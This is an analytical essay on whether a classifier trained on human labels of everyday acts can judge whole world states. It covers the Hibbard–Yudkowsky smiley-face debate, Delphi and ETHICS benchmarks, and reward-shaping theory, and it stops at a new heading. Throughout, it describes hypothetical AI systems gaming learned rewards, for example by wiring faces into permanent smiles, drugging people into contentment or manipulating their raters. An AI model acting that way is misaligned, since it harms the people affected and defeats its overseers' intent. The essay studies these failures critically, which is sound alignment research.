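# Can a Classifier Trained on Human Judgements of Good and Bad Actions Judge Large-Scale World States?

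## The proposal and the terms it uses

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Nobody knows how to write human values down as rules precise enough for a machine, so value learning gives the machine examples instead. In the simplest version, people label many actions as good or bad, and a learning algorithm fits a function that reproduces their labels. The hope is that if the function also judges new actions correctly, it may judge larger matters correctly too, and a powerful AI could consult it before changing the world.

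As a procedure, the proposal has four steps.

1. Collect a large number of descriptions of actions, such as "she found a wallet on the bus and handed it to the driver".
2. Ask people (raters, or annotators) to label each description good or bad.
3. Train a classifier on the descriptions and their labels.
4. Have an AI system predict the state of the world that each of its possible plans would bring about, and run the classifier on the prediction. The system then picks the plan with the highest score, or discards every plan that scores below some threshold.

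A classifier is a trained model that assigns a label or a score to a described action or state. Each action description a in the training data has a label y, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. Training fits a function f so that f(a) is close to y across the labelled examples. Step 4 then computes f(s), where s is a world state, meaning the condition of a whole society or civilisation. A system that chooses by score looks for the plan p with the highest expected value of f(s), which is the sum over all states s of P(s given p) × f(s). Much of the argument about the proposal concerns this change in input from actions to world states.

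Almost everyone will mark the return of a lost wallet as good, and a classifier trained on thousands of such examples will probably score a returned umbrella correctly as well. The same classifier can be given a description of a world government that has ended both war and dissent. This resembles some actions that raters marked good, such as a bystander breaking up a fight, and some that they marked bad, such as a manager silencing a colleague who complained. The classifier will weight these resemblances according to its training and return a number, perhaps 0.8, in the same format as the umbrella's score, whether or not that number is reliable.

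The umbrella case lies inside the training distribution, the range of cases from which the labelled examples came. Scoring the world government is extrapolation, because it lies outside that range. The standard way to estimate a classifier's error rate is to test it on labelled cases held back from training. This gives a fair estimate only for further cases of the same kind, so even a perfect score on held-back cases about wallets and umbrellas would not tell us the error rate for governments.

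### Classifiers that steer other systems

A reward model is a classifier or scorer whose output trains or steers another system. Engineers use them routinely. Stanford's *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning*, a set of lecture slides from 2025, gives the example of a robot that has to put a pencil case behind a notebook. An engineer collects images of success and failure and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The robot then learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries out behaviour and shifts towards whatever earns more reward, with the classifier's output as the reward. In one robot experiment on the slides, which started from 50 demonstrations, direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time and reinforcement learning with a learned classifier succeeded 62% of the time. So the second half of the proposal, in which a learned score drives behaviour, works in small settings.

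Raters don't have to give absolute verdicts either. They can compare two outputs and say which is better, which the Stanford slides describe as the easier task. The reward model then assigns each output x a score r(x), and the estimated probability that a rater prefers x to z is σ(r(x) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 100 to every score would leave the fit unchanged, so comparisons alone don't set a threshold between good and bad. This hardly matters for a system that only chooses the better of two plans, but a system that has to veto bad plans must get its threshold from somewhere else.

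Labelling can be static, where raters judge a fixed set of cases, or dynamic, where they judge outputs of the system that is training on their labels. Dynamic labelling is worth the extra work because a reinforcement learner seeks out high-scoring states, and according to the slides, these may simply be states on which the classifier never trained. The fix proposed in the slides is to add every state the robot visits to the examples of failure and retrain the classifier, keeping the success and failure classes equally large in each batch. This needs no further human labels. Some visited states will be successes mislabelled as failures, but because the classes are balanced, the classifier should still give real successes a score of at least 0.5.

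This method does not carry over easily to moral judgement because it requires examples of successful end states. Photographs of a pencil case in the right place are easy to collect, but no one has a collection of civilisations that turned out well. A moral reward model would therefore need human feedback during training, and the system would then influence what its judges see. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre and John Wentworth distinguish this problem of dynamic feedback from the problem of biased ratings.

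### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

The plan of training a recogniser first and then building it into a stronger system's values dates back to at least 2001. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed it in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for *Computer Graphics*. He objected to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because laws are ambiguous and applying them takes judgement, so a machine bound by laws might behave like "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Emotions help animals learn by reinforcing some behaviours and discouraging others, and Hibbard wanted to give machines the emotion of love for all humans. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values.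 These machines would then learn to predict future human happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth, and would treat the predictions as values too.

Hibbard's labels apply to expressions of happiness rather than to acts, so his recogniser detects a sign of welfare, while the other classifier has to judge whether acts are good or bad. The two plans otherwise have the same structure. People label small, familiar cases, a recogniser is trained on those labels, and a stronger system chooses what to do using the recogniser's output on predicted futures. Hibbard also saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die. If three people have happiness levels of 2, 8 and 8, the average is 6, and the death of the first raises it to 8. His model was instead a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed, but he does not specify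 in the column how to program this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk and co-founder of what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had been attacking the idea for years before his best-known essay on it. Hibbard (2003), in a mailing-list thread headed "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis", quotes his argument that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy a recogniser of happy faces, voices and gestures. The system would seem to work until it had the physical power to replace people with mannequins. By 2006 Yudkowsky had replaced the mannequins with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" in a draft chapter on AI and existential risk. Hibbard (2006) objected at once, accusing Yudkowsky of refuting a different idea, one tied to a particular kind of neural network. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build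 a recogniser more accurate than any human. His *Reply to AIRisk* adds that reinforcement learning is a framework that separates a system's motives from its means, not a single algorithm. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled Hibbard out in the chapter because Hibbard had put his into print.

The point about frameworks is correct but does not help Hibbard much. Any learning algorithm has to generalise from a finite number of labelled cases to cases that nobody labelled, and *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's essay of August 2008, criticises this step. It opens with a story that Yudkowsky admits may be apocryphal. Researchers for the US Army trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network correctly classified another 100 photographs that the researchers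 had held back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the photographs of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

He then generalises the point by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept here sorts every possible image into "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image fixes one of those yes-or-no choices, so n distinct labelled images still leave 2^(2^65,536 − n) concepts that fit the data perfectly. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in one way and not another, determines which of these it selects. Suppose the training set contains three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats,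 a boat and a car as negative ones, and the system is later shown a molecular smiley face. The training set gives no basis for choosing between a concept that fits it and counts the face as a smile and one that fits it and does not.

Taken alone, this argument proves too much, because it applies equally to cats, and networks have learned to recognise cats in photographs they were not trained on. Counting shows that the data do not determine the concept, but not that a given learner will learn a bad one. Later work also weakened one of Yudkowsky's own comparisons. He mocked the idea of making a chess program by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves, but DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength by combining a search over moves with a network trained on the results of its own games. Chess, unlike morality, has rules that determine the winner however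 strange the position, and AlphaZero kept playing new games as it improved, so it had correct labels for the positions its search led it into.

Yudkowsky's better argument is about what kind of concept "good" is. What people count as a smile depends on what they want the concept for. They can see that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile, yet someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa smiles. New technology also creates cases that call for considerations no earlier case involved. His example is Terri Schiavo, the American patient at the centre of a long legal fight over the withdrawal of life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder. The people labelling those pictures would have had no reason to think about a body that breathes while much of the brain is gone, so their labels would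 not reflect how they would judge one. The world government is a similar case, because someone who labels returning a wallet as good has no reason to consider what a society loses when nobody may object.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, agreed that happy faces are too shallow a goal but argued that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. He thought a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that were its goal, but not because it failed to tell a smiling face from a happy person, since "It's not that stupid." A later commenter replied that the problem would arise earlier, with a system smart enough to build its successors but too limited to understand human values.

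Either the AI's general model of the world or the classifier could learn human values, and the disagreement depends on which is meant. The world model will improve as the AI does, while somebody trains the classifier at a particular time and then installs it as the goal. Legg is surely right about the world model, but the proposal relies on the classifier. Even if a mature system understands very well what its makers meant, that understanding won't correct the score it is maximising unless somebody has connected the two. Unlike in 2008, a classifier can now start from a language model that already contains a great deal of human moral vocabulary, so the gap between the classifier and the world model may be much smaller than Yudkowsky supposed.

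Yudkowsky also argued that the plan would fail even if the classifier agreed with Hibbard about every human facial expression. While the system is weak, it behaves well because it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it wires faces into permanent smiles and copies them. A commenter who found the molecular faces silly offered a less fanciful example, a drug in the water supply that leaves everybody content. Hibbard had by then revised the plan. From 2004, expressions of human agreement were to reinforce the definition of happiness, and happiness was to reinforce everything else. Yudkowsky thought the system would then pursue things that resemble programmers saying yes instead of things that resemble smiles.

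### What the labels are labels of

The essay also jokingly describes the simplest form of the plan, which is to show a neural network a few good things and a few not-good things, then connect the resulting classifier to a system that maximises expected utility. People still propose the plan seriously. "Why won't this alignment plan work?", a question on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a version in which humans rate a list of actions. One answer raises three difficulties unrelated to the smiley-face example.

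One problem is that the ratings will be wrong in predictable directions. Suppose each rating equals the true value v plus a bias b that raters share plus some individual noise. Averaging over many raters shrinks the noise towards zero and leaves v + b. If most people underrate harm to those they never see, adding more raters won't correct the error, and a system searching hard for high scores will tend to find outcomes where b is large.

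Another problem is that whether an act is good or bad depends on its context. Handing a wallet to a man at the door is fine if he owns it, but less so if he stole it from its owner. A longer description helps, but someone has to decide which facts to include, and that decision is already a large part of the moral judgement.

The answer calls both of these relatively easy and says the hard problem is what the "list of actions" contains. If the entries are sentences, something has to ensure that what the AI will do matches what the raters understood each sentence to mean. "Ended the war", for example, could describe a negotiated peace or a massacre. Recordings of an AI acting in a simulation would avoid this mismatch, but lessons from the simulation would then have to hold in the physical world. This ranking of the problems seems right for an AI that acts through machinery or code. It is less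 obviously right for one that only compares written descriptions, where the shared bias may well do more damage.

Supporters and critics of the plan often talk past each other because it raises several questions at once. Hibbard's promise of superhuman recognition concerns how well a classifier extends to new cases; the permanently wired smile concerns what happens when a system searches for a high score, and would remain a worry if the recognition were perfect. The questions are these:

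- Do small-scale labels imply large-scale ones? Two people could agree about every wallet and still disagree about the world government.
- Can people supply the large-scale labels directly, and would they give the same answer next week, or to a differently worded description?
- Can someone corrupt the labels, for instance by talking the raters into approving of the government, and could the system that is training on them do it?
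- Given sound labels, does the learned function extend to unfamiliar cases as the raters would wish?
- Does the function still rank outcomes correctly once a capable system searches through an enormous number of plans for the one that scores best?

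## How well classifiers learn everyday moral judgements

A classifier can learn to judge everyday actions, such as those involving wallets and umbrellas, as all five questions assume. But the meaning of its scores depends on how people labelled the cases and which cases they left out.

A moral classifier usually starts from a language model, which has already learned to predict text and represents each description as a long list of numbers. An extra layer turns those numbers into a probability p that the label is "good". For each labelled example, the training algorithm computes a loss, which measures disagreement with the rater. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p when the rater said "good" and −ln(1 − p) when the rater said "bad". If the rater said "good", an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters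 to lower the loss, usually going through the training set several times. Researchers then test the model on examples held back from training.

Suppose 70% of raters would call an act good, and a classifier outputs a probability p that it is good. The average cross-entropy loss is then −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. The classifier's output therefore estimates the share of raters who would approve, not how good the act is. Giving a stranger directions might score 0.99 and giving a stranger a kidney 0.95, because a few raters think the donor reckless. A system that picks the highest-scoring act would give directions. Asking raters to compare the two acts would probably correct the order.

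The score of a new case depends on which labelled cases the model treats as similar to it. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, analysed this for a simple type of learner, whose prediction for a new action is a weighted sum of old ratings, k*ᵀK⁻¹y. Here y lists the ratings of the old actions, K holds the similarity of each old action to every other, and k* holds the similarity of the new action to each old one. Under their simplifying assumptions, an error in k* makes the prediction worse than an equal error in K does. They also ran simulations in which an agent repeatedly chose among described actions and received human ratings as rewards. Agents whose similarity judgements resembled people's learned faster, chose fewer harmful actions while learning and did better on actions they had not seen. A neural network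 is more complicated, but the formula shows why the umbrella is easier to score than the world government, since nobody disputes that the umbrella case resembles the wallet case.

### ETHICS and its filtered cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the first large tests of this kind, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples called ETHICS. English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain supplied the judgements, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The part closest to the proposal covers commonsense morality. In each scenario, a narrator describes something they did, and the label records whether they clearly should not have done it. About 10,000 of these scenarios are a sentence or two long, and another 11,000, taken from the discussion site Reddit, are up to six paragraphs long.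 Other parts cover whether an excuse is reasonable, whether a reason justifies treating someone differently, which character trait a story illustrates, and which of two experiences is more pleasant.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out hard moral questions. They had additional workers relabel the examples and discarded any example with low agreement. They also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might have good reason to do it. These choices make the benchmark clean, but a high score shows only that a classifier agrees with people where people already agree with one another.

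The dataset also contains very little about whole societies. The pleasantness task trains a utility function U so that U(s₁) > U(s₂) whenever people find s₁ more pleasant than s₂. The proposal needs a similar function for world states, but the states in this task are experiences such as learning of a cancer diagnosis on one's birthday or wedding day. In a single encouraging case, a small language model correctly labelled an example from the paper that alludes to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

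Hendrycks and colleagues described the performance of the language models of the time as low but promising. A later experiment by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, shows how much the score depends on the choice of test cases. They compared T5-11B, a general language model with 11 billion parameters, with Delphi, a model derived from T5-11B that they had trained on moral judgements. They trained each model on 100 examples per task, then tested it on the regular test set and a harder one.

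| ETHICS task | What counts as one correct answer | Delphi: regular / hard (%) | T5-11B: regular / hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | one verdict | 81.0 / 69.0 | 69.9 / 55.4 |
| Pleasantness | the order of a pair | 84.9 / 76.0 | 82.8 / 70.4 |
| Justice | all four related verdicts | 55.6 / 43.3 | 33.9 / 21.1 |
| Duties | all four related verdicts | 49.6 / 31.0 | 16.9 / 11.0 |
| Virtues | all five related verdicts | 29.5 / 18.2 | 1.6 / 0.8 |

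The low figures in the last three rows partly reflect the scoring. If errors within a group were independent, Delphi's 55.6% on justice would correspond to about 86% on single verdicts, since 0.86⁴ is roughly 0.55. The fall on the hard test is more worrying. On commonsense morality, Delphi's score fell 12 points, even though its earlier training had included short scenarios from that task, and T5-11B scored not far above chance.

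### Delphi

Delphi was the most ambitious attempt to carry out the first three steps of the proposal. Its training material, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, all from existing datasets labelled by crowdworkers. The largest source contains 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations taken from Reddit, an advice column and a set of short stories. A typical rule is that it is rude to run the blender at five in the morning. Jiang and colleagues rewrote such material as statements, questions, and descriptions of the act with and without its background. They also reversed judgements automatically to produce statements that Delphi should reject. This expansion accounts for about 1.2 million of the examples, so the number of separate human judgements is far below 1.7 million.

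Given a situation, Delphi returned a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". The paper reports 92.8% accuracy on validation data and 93.0% on the test set. These figures average two evaluations in which groups of three raters decided, by majority, whether Delphi's phrase was a plausible judgement. Delphi matched the dataset's own three-class label about 80% of the time. Training on moral judgements clearly helped, but by less than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction gives a score of 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3 without any examples, but GPT-3 reached 82.8% with thirty examples in the prompt.

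To test sensitivity to context, the team wrote 259 cases by altering details of simple situations. Delphi got 88.7% of them right, against 75.4% for the best GPT-3 result. It judged ignoring a friend's phone call rude, but acceptable after a fight with that friend, and it disapproved of mowing the lawn late at night except in the middle of nowhere. The team also trained a smaller model only on simple situations without added context, which make up about 7% of the data. That model did worse on complex situations than one trained on a random 1% containing both simple and elaborate cases. Having more simple examples did not make up for the lack of examples showing how circumstances change a judgement, which matters for any proposal that relies on small-scale labels.

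Jiang and colleagues also tested the second half of the proposal on a very small scale. They had a language model write stories one sentence at a time, with five candidates for each sentence, and usually kept the candidate with the highest Delphi score. Raters scored these stories 12% to 31% higher than the best alternative on measures such as care, fairness and the effects on the characters, and the quality of the language hardly changed. A learned moral score can therefore improve another system's choices, at least when the choice is among five ordinary sentences.

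### Errors, including one about genocide

Some of Delphi's mistakes came from small changes in wording. It judged practising the drums okay at noon and at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat cruel when done "in secret" but okay "if others don't see it". In the worst error that Jiang and colleagues report, Delphi called "performing genocide" wrong but judged it okay "if it creates jobs". They explain that innocuous phrases that usually accompany good actions could flip the verdict on a terrible one. An accuracy score gives this error the same weight as the one about drums, so a classifier can score 93% and still be useless as a safeguard against catastrophe.

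The public found similar failures after the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how easily visitors drew racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. The website gained a disclaimer within days and later terms that users had to accept. Delphi labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children okay, and labelled it wasteful only at $15 billion. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's admission that Delphi struggled with possibly unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. It also raises the question of what the correct answer would be for someone who steals to feed hungry children, which more accurate training would not settle.

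In its most systematic check, the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi did not agree with 1.3% of all the statements and about 6% of those about socio-economic groups. When the team changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so Delphi had apparently treated some of the original statements as claims about how the world is. Descriptions of societies have the same ambiguity, and a rater or classifier can easily confuse whether a description is accurate with whether the society it describes is desirable.

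The team then collected 78,131 queries from the public demo and asked people to correct Delphi's answers. Training on the corrections produced Delphi+, which failed on 0.68% of the original statements. This dynamic labelling worked only on mistakes that somebody had thought to look for.

### Opinions turned into verdicts

Critics raised an objection to Delphi that better accuracy would not answer. Delphi's training data records what some people, mostly in the United States, think of certain acts, but an output such as "it's wrong" reads as a moral judgement. The critics argued that a system which turns the most common opinion into a verdict cannot avoid telling people what to think, and that it may entrench majority views. They added that anyone describing moral opinion should expect conflicting judgements, but that a moral standard cannot be made by simply combining them.

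Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi is descriptive, like the World Values Survey, which publishes the prevailing moral views of many countries without endorsing them. They compared their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to find common principles by studying many people's judgements of particular cases. They argued that conflicting judgements are no obstacle in principle, because moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them. They also accepted Rawls's later view that general principles of justice must correct shared prejudice, and they opposed using Delphi as a moral authority.

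The reply about conflicting inputs is right. The survey comparison is weaker, because survey results show who responded and how their answers divided, while Delphi gave everyone the same answer, "it's rude". More importantly, the defence does not apply to the proposal, because a system that vetoes plans by their score uses a prediction of opinion as a moral standard. Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that this step needs further argument, which they do not supply. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. By then, general-purpose models had advanced far beyond GPT-3.

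### What agreement means in newer tests

Recent studies report "agreement" or "alignment" with quite different meanings. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, with between 0.27 billion and roughly 1,000 billion parameters, on dilemmas from the Moral Machine. That online experiment had gathered 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The scenarios vary nine factors, including the age, species and number of the potential victims. For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much a change in it alters the probability of a choice. This gives every model a list of nine weights, which he compared with the average human weights:

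D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's weights and h₁ to h₉ are the human weights. If a model favoured the young by 0.6 and people favoured them by 0.5, and the other eight weights matched, D would be 0.1.

Larger models came closer to the human average. Their distance from it, D, was roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters reduce the distance by about 21%, and on this trend halving it would take about 1,000 times as many. Size accounted for about half of the variation. Models that reason at length before answering came closer still, especially the smaller ones. Release date made no detectable difference once Takemoto controlled for size, but nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025. Because respondents disagree, a model with a perfect score would match an average that may not describe any real person.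 Every case is a single car crash, so the study doesn't test judgements at the scale of a society.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), by the independent researcher Madur, tested how closely language models agree with one another. Madur gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, once with instant answers and once with extended reasoning. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.78 for instant answers and 0.79 with reasoning. Reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of a model's yes-or-no verdicts, and more often changed the ethical theory the model named in support. When Madur reworded ten scenarios without changing their meaning, every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of them, which is clearly more consistent than Delphi was in the drum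 and cat examples.

Despite the high average agreement, the models disagreed on 21 scenarios when answering instantly. Agreement on these was close to chance, with an α of 0.08, and rose to 0.23 with reasoning, although the uncertainty range for the gain includes zero. Some increase was likely even if reasoning had no effect, because Madur had selected these scenarios for their disagreement, and a second round of noisy answers would tend to bring the models closer. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show whether the models were right or shared a mistake from similar training text. It comes closer than the others to large-scale questions, because ten of its 100 scenarios concern contemporary issues, including several policy matters such as geoengineering, predictive policing and an AI race. However, ten scenarios are too few to establish much, and human answers to such questions may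 be unstable.

*Morality is Contextual* by Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements of acts whose acceptability depends on circumstances. The researchers wrote 50 variants of each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. In a survey, 101 participants answered "blame", "neutral" or "support". In one case, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% supported the farmer, 18% blamed him and the rest were neutral, so a single label of "support" would leave out the views of the other 41%.

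Their system, COMETH, keeps the whole distribution of answers. It groups scenarios about the same act when people's answers follow a similar pattern, and a language model then lists features that the scenarios in a group share, such as an armed attacker. COMETH learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to place a scenario in a group, which supplies the predicted answer. This prediction matched the participants' most common answer about 60% of the time. Language models that received the scenario directly matched it about 30% of the time, slightly less than random guessing among the three possible answers would. These were open models of modest size, so the result is little evidence about the best current systems. Much of the gap between COMETH's 60% and Delphi's 93% comes from the choice of cases, since Morlat and colleagues sought out ambiguous cases, which ETHICS had excluded.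 Only the scenarios about illegal protest, one sixth of the total, directly concern politics, and even there participants judged the protester's act, not the society that might result.

### Written principles in place of labels

Developers of general-purpose models no longer rely on raw labels of good and bad. Madur lists the methods used to train the five models he covers: written principles and human comparisons for Anthropic's Claude, human comparisons and supervised reasoning for GPT-5.5, feedback from AI for Gemini, and various forms of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek and Qwen. In the approach based on written principles, known as Constitutional AI and dating from 2022, people write the principles and a model produces most of the labels. A model first drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model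 then compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits the principles. Developers use these choices to train the reward model for the next stage.

A principle can cover a subject that never comes up in everyday cases. "Do not help anyone take unaccountable control of a country" applies directly to the world government, whereas a classifier trained on raw labels would have to infer a similar rule from cases about bystanders and managers. People can also read a principle, argue about it and change it without relabelling thousands of cases. But the model giving the feedback still has to interpret the principle, and it may not count a government that ended all war as the kind of control the principle was meant to prevent. If one model supplies all the feedback, its misreading will bias all the labels in the same way.

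The training also differs from what the proposal requires because it rewards answers, which are acts of the AI system in a conversation, and leaves the value of a resulting world state to be inferred. Researchers can elicit preferences between world states from models, but training a model to answer a question about war responsibly does not by itself teach it how good a world without war would be if nobody in it could object.

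## Whether verdicts on acts determine the value of states

Raters usually judge an act against what else the person could have done. A soldier who spares a prisoner gets the same label, "good", as a bus passenger who hands in a lost wallet, even though the soldier is at war. The label shows that each chose well, but not how good or bad their situations were. A classifier could therefore reproduce every such label and still rate the war as a better situation than the bus ride.

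### Reward, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has a vocabulary that makes this precise. The world is in some state s, an agent takes an act a, and the world moves to a next state s′. A reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such step. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. Three other quantities follow from the reward:

- The state value V(s) is the expected total of discounted rewards from s onwards, if the agent acts as well as possible.
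- The action value Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes act a and then acts as well as possible.
- The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s). It is zero for the best act in a situation and negative for any worse one.

An act label carries information about A because it reflects how an act compares with its alternatives. But step 4 of the proposal, which scores predicted world states, needs V, or at least a function that ranks states in the same order as V.

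Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how far these can come apart. Engineers often add extra rewards as hints to speed up learning, and the paper asks which additions leave the best behaviour unchanged. The answer uses a potential, a function Φ that assigns any number you like to each state. The engineer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

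[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because everything except −Φ(s₀) cancels with a term in the next bracket. Every path out of s₀ loses the same amount. The new state value is V(s) − Φ(s) and the new action value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the advantage, which is the difference between them, stays exactly as it was. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any other change may make a worse course of action look best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

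Suppose one country is at peace, P, another is in an endless war, W, and γ is 0.9. Keeping the peace earns a reward of 1 every year, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The best act available in W is sparing prisoners, which earns 0.2 a year, for a discounted total of 2. Let Φ(P) = 9 and Φ(W) = 0.

| Situation and act | Reward | Q | A | New reward | New Q | New A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
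| P: keep the peace | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| P: start the war | 0 | 1.8 | −8.2 | −9 | −7.2 | −8.2 |
| W: spare prisoners | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| W: kill prisoners | −0.8 | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | 1 | −1 |

The value of a state is the Q-value of its best act, so P's value falls from 10 to 1 while W's stays at 2. P now ranks below W, even though every act's advantage is unchanged.

Two raters, one with each set of values, would agree on every act in the table and on how much worse one act is than another. The first thinks war is a terrible condition for a country, which is why nobody should start one. The second thinks a country at war is slightly better off than one at peace, but regards starting a war as monstrous in itself. A classifier trained on their labels could end up with either rater's view of war.

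An agent that maximised the second rater's rewards in full would still keep the peace, because it would lose 9 by starting the war. The problem is that step 4 scores only the end state, which leaves out the reward for starting the war. That reward contains the second rater's whole objection. Without it, the system picks W because 2 is more than 1.

Labels of "good" and "bad" hold even less information than the advantages do. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated what unlimited data of different kinds would reveal about a reward function. If the data show only which acts are best in each situation, any function can serve as V, provided the rewards keep those acts best. Such data also don't determine how serious each wrong is. The labels would be the same if killing prisoners had an advantage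 of −8.2 and starting the war had one of −1.

### What would narrow the choice

One way to reduce this freedom is to let rewards depend on the state alone. In the example, killed prisoners would then have to count as a feature of the country's condition. The added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) may no longer depend on where an act leads, and since people in P can bring about either P or W, the two potentials must be equal, which makes the reversal impossible. The values of two worlds can still shift relative to each other if nobody can ever choose between them, directly or through a chain of other choices. Skalse and colleagues conclude that in most environments this restriction limits the possible reshapings but does not eliminate them. The restriction also assumes that acts matter only through the states they produce, which anyone who thinks lying is wrong even when it does no harm would reject.

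Fixed endings also help, because the potential must be zero in a terminal state, where the process stops and no more reward follows. Totalling the rewards then preserves the order of all endings reachable from the same starting point. Chess has such endings, but a civilisation has no agreed final state. Someone could total the rewards in the year 2100, but choosing that date would itself be a judgement about what counts, and a disastrous one if the plan that scored best in 2100 led to ruin in 2101.

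The most direct remedy is to collect labels that compare different situations. Suppose raters compare sequences of events of any length, including a single step against nothing happening, and choose x over z with probability σ(r(x) − r(z)), the formula used in reward models. If 73% of them would rather the step happened, its reward is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Enough of these comparisons determine the reward for every possible step, so no potential can be added. If raters compare only complete histories, a potential can be added only if it takes the same value at every starting point, so the labels still determine whether P or W is the better place to start.

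These results depend on unlimited data and on raters whose errors follow the formula exactly. The errors are useful because the share of raters who choose the worse option shows how close the two options are. Raters who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of their preferences. The larger difficulty is that someone has to compare a history that begins in peace with one that begins in war. That comparison is already a large-scale label, and there are none in a collection of verdicts on everyday acts involving wallets, drums and late-night lawnmowing.

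Another kind of ambiguity appears when the world changes. Suppose a surgical operation succeeds half the time. A reward function that gives 4 for success and −2 for failure averages 1, as does one that gives 1 for either outcome. Data about whether surgeons should operate cannot distinguish the two. If new technology makes the operation always succeed, its reward is 4 under the first function and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities of an act's outcomes have changed, a very broad class of data leaves the learned reward for that act essentially unconstrained. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, so it does not apply to rewards on states alone. Most kinds of data are good enough for finding the best behaviour when the environment does not change, which may be why the problem gets little notice in ordinary engineering.

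A defender of the proposal can fairly object that no sensible learner would pick up the second rater's values, because loving war and hating its outbreak is a strange combination, and the simplest explanation of the labels is that war is bad. The proof, like Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts, shows only what is consistent with the data, and a learner's inductive bias may exclude the silly cases. I think this is right for war, at least if the classifier starts from a language model whose training text describes thousands of wars. But then the ranking comes from the text, and the act labels add little. A world government that has ended both war and dissent is a harder case, because the text includes both praise and condemnation of such governments, and labels on acts involving wallets don't determine which view the classifier should adopt.

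### Do human preferences track regret?

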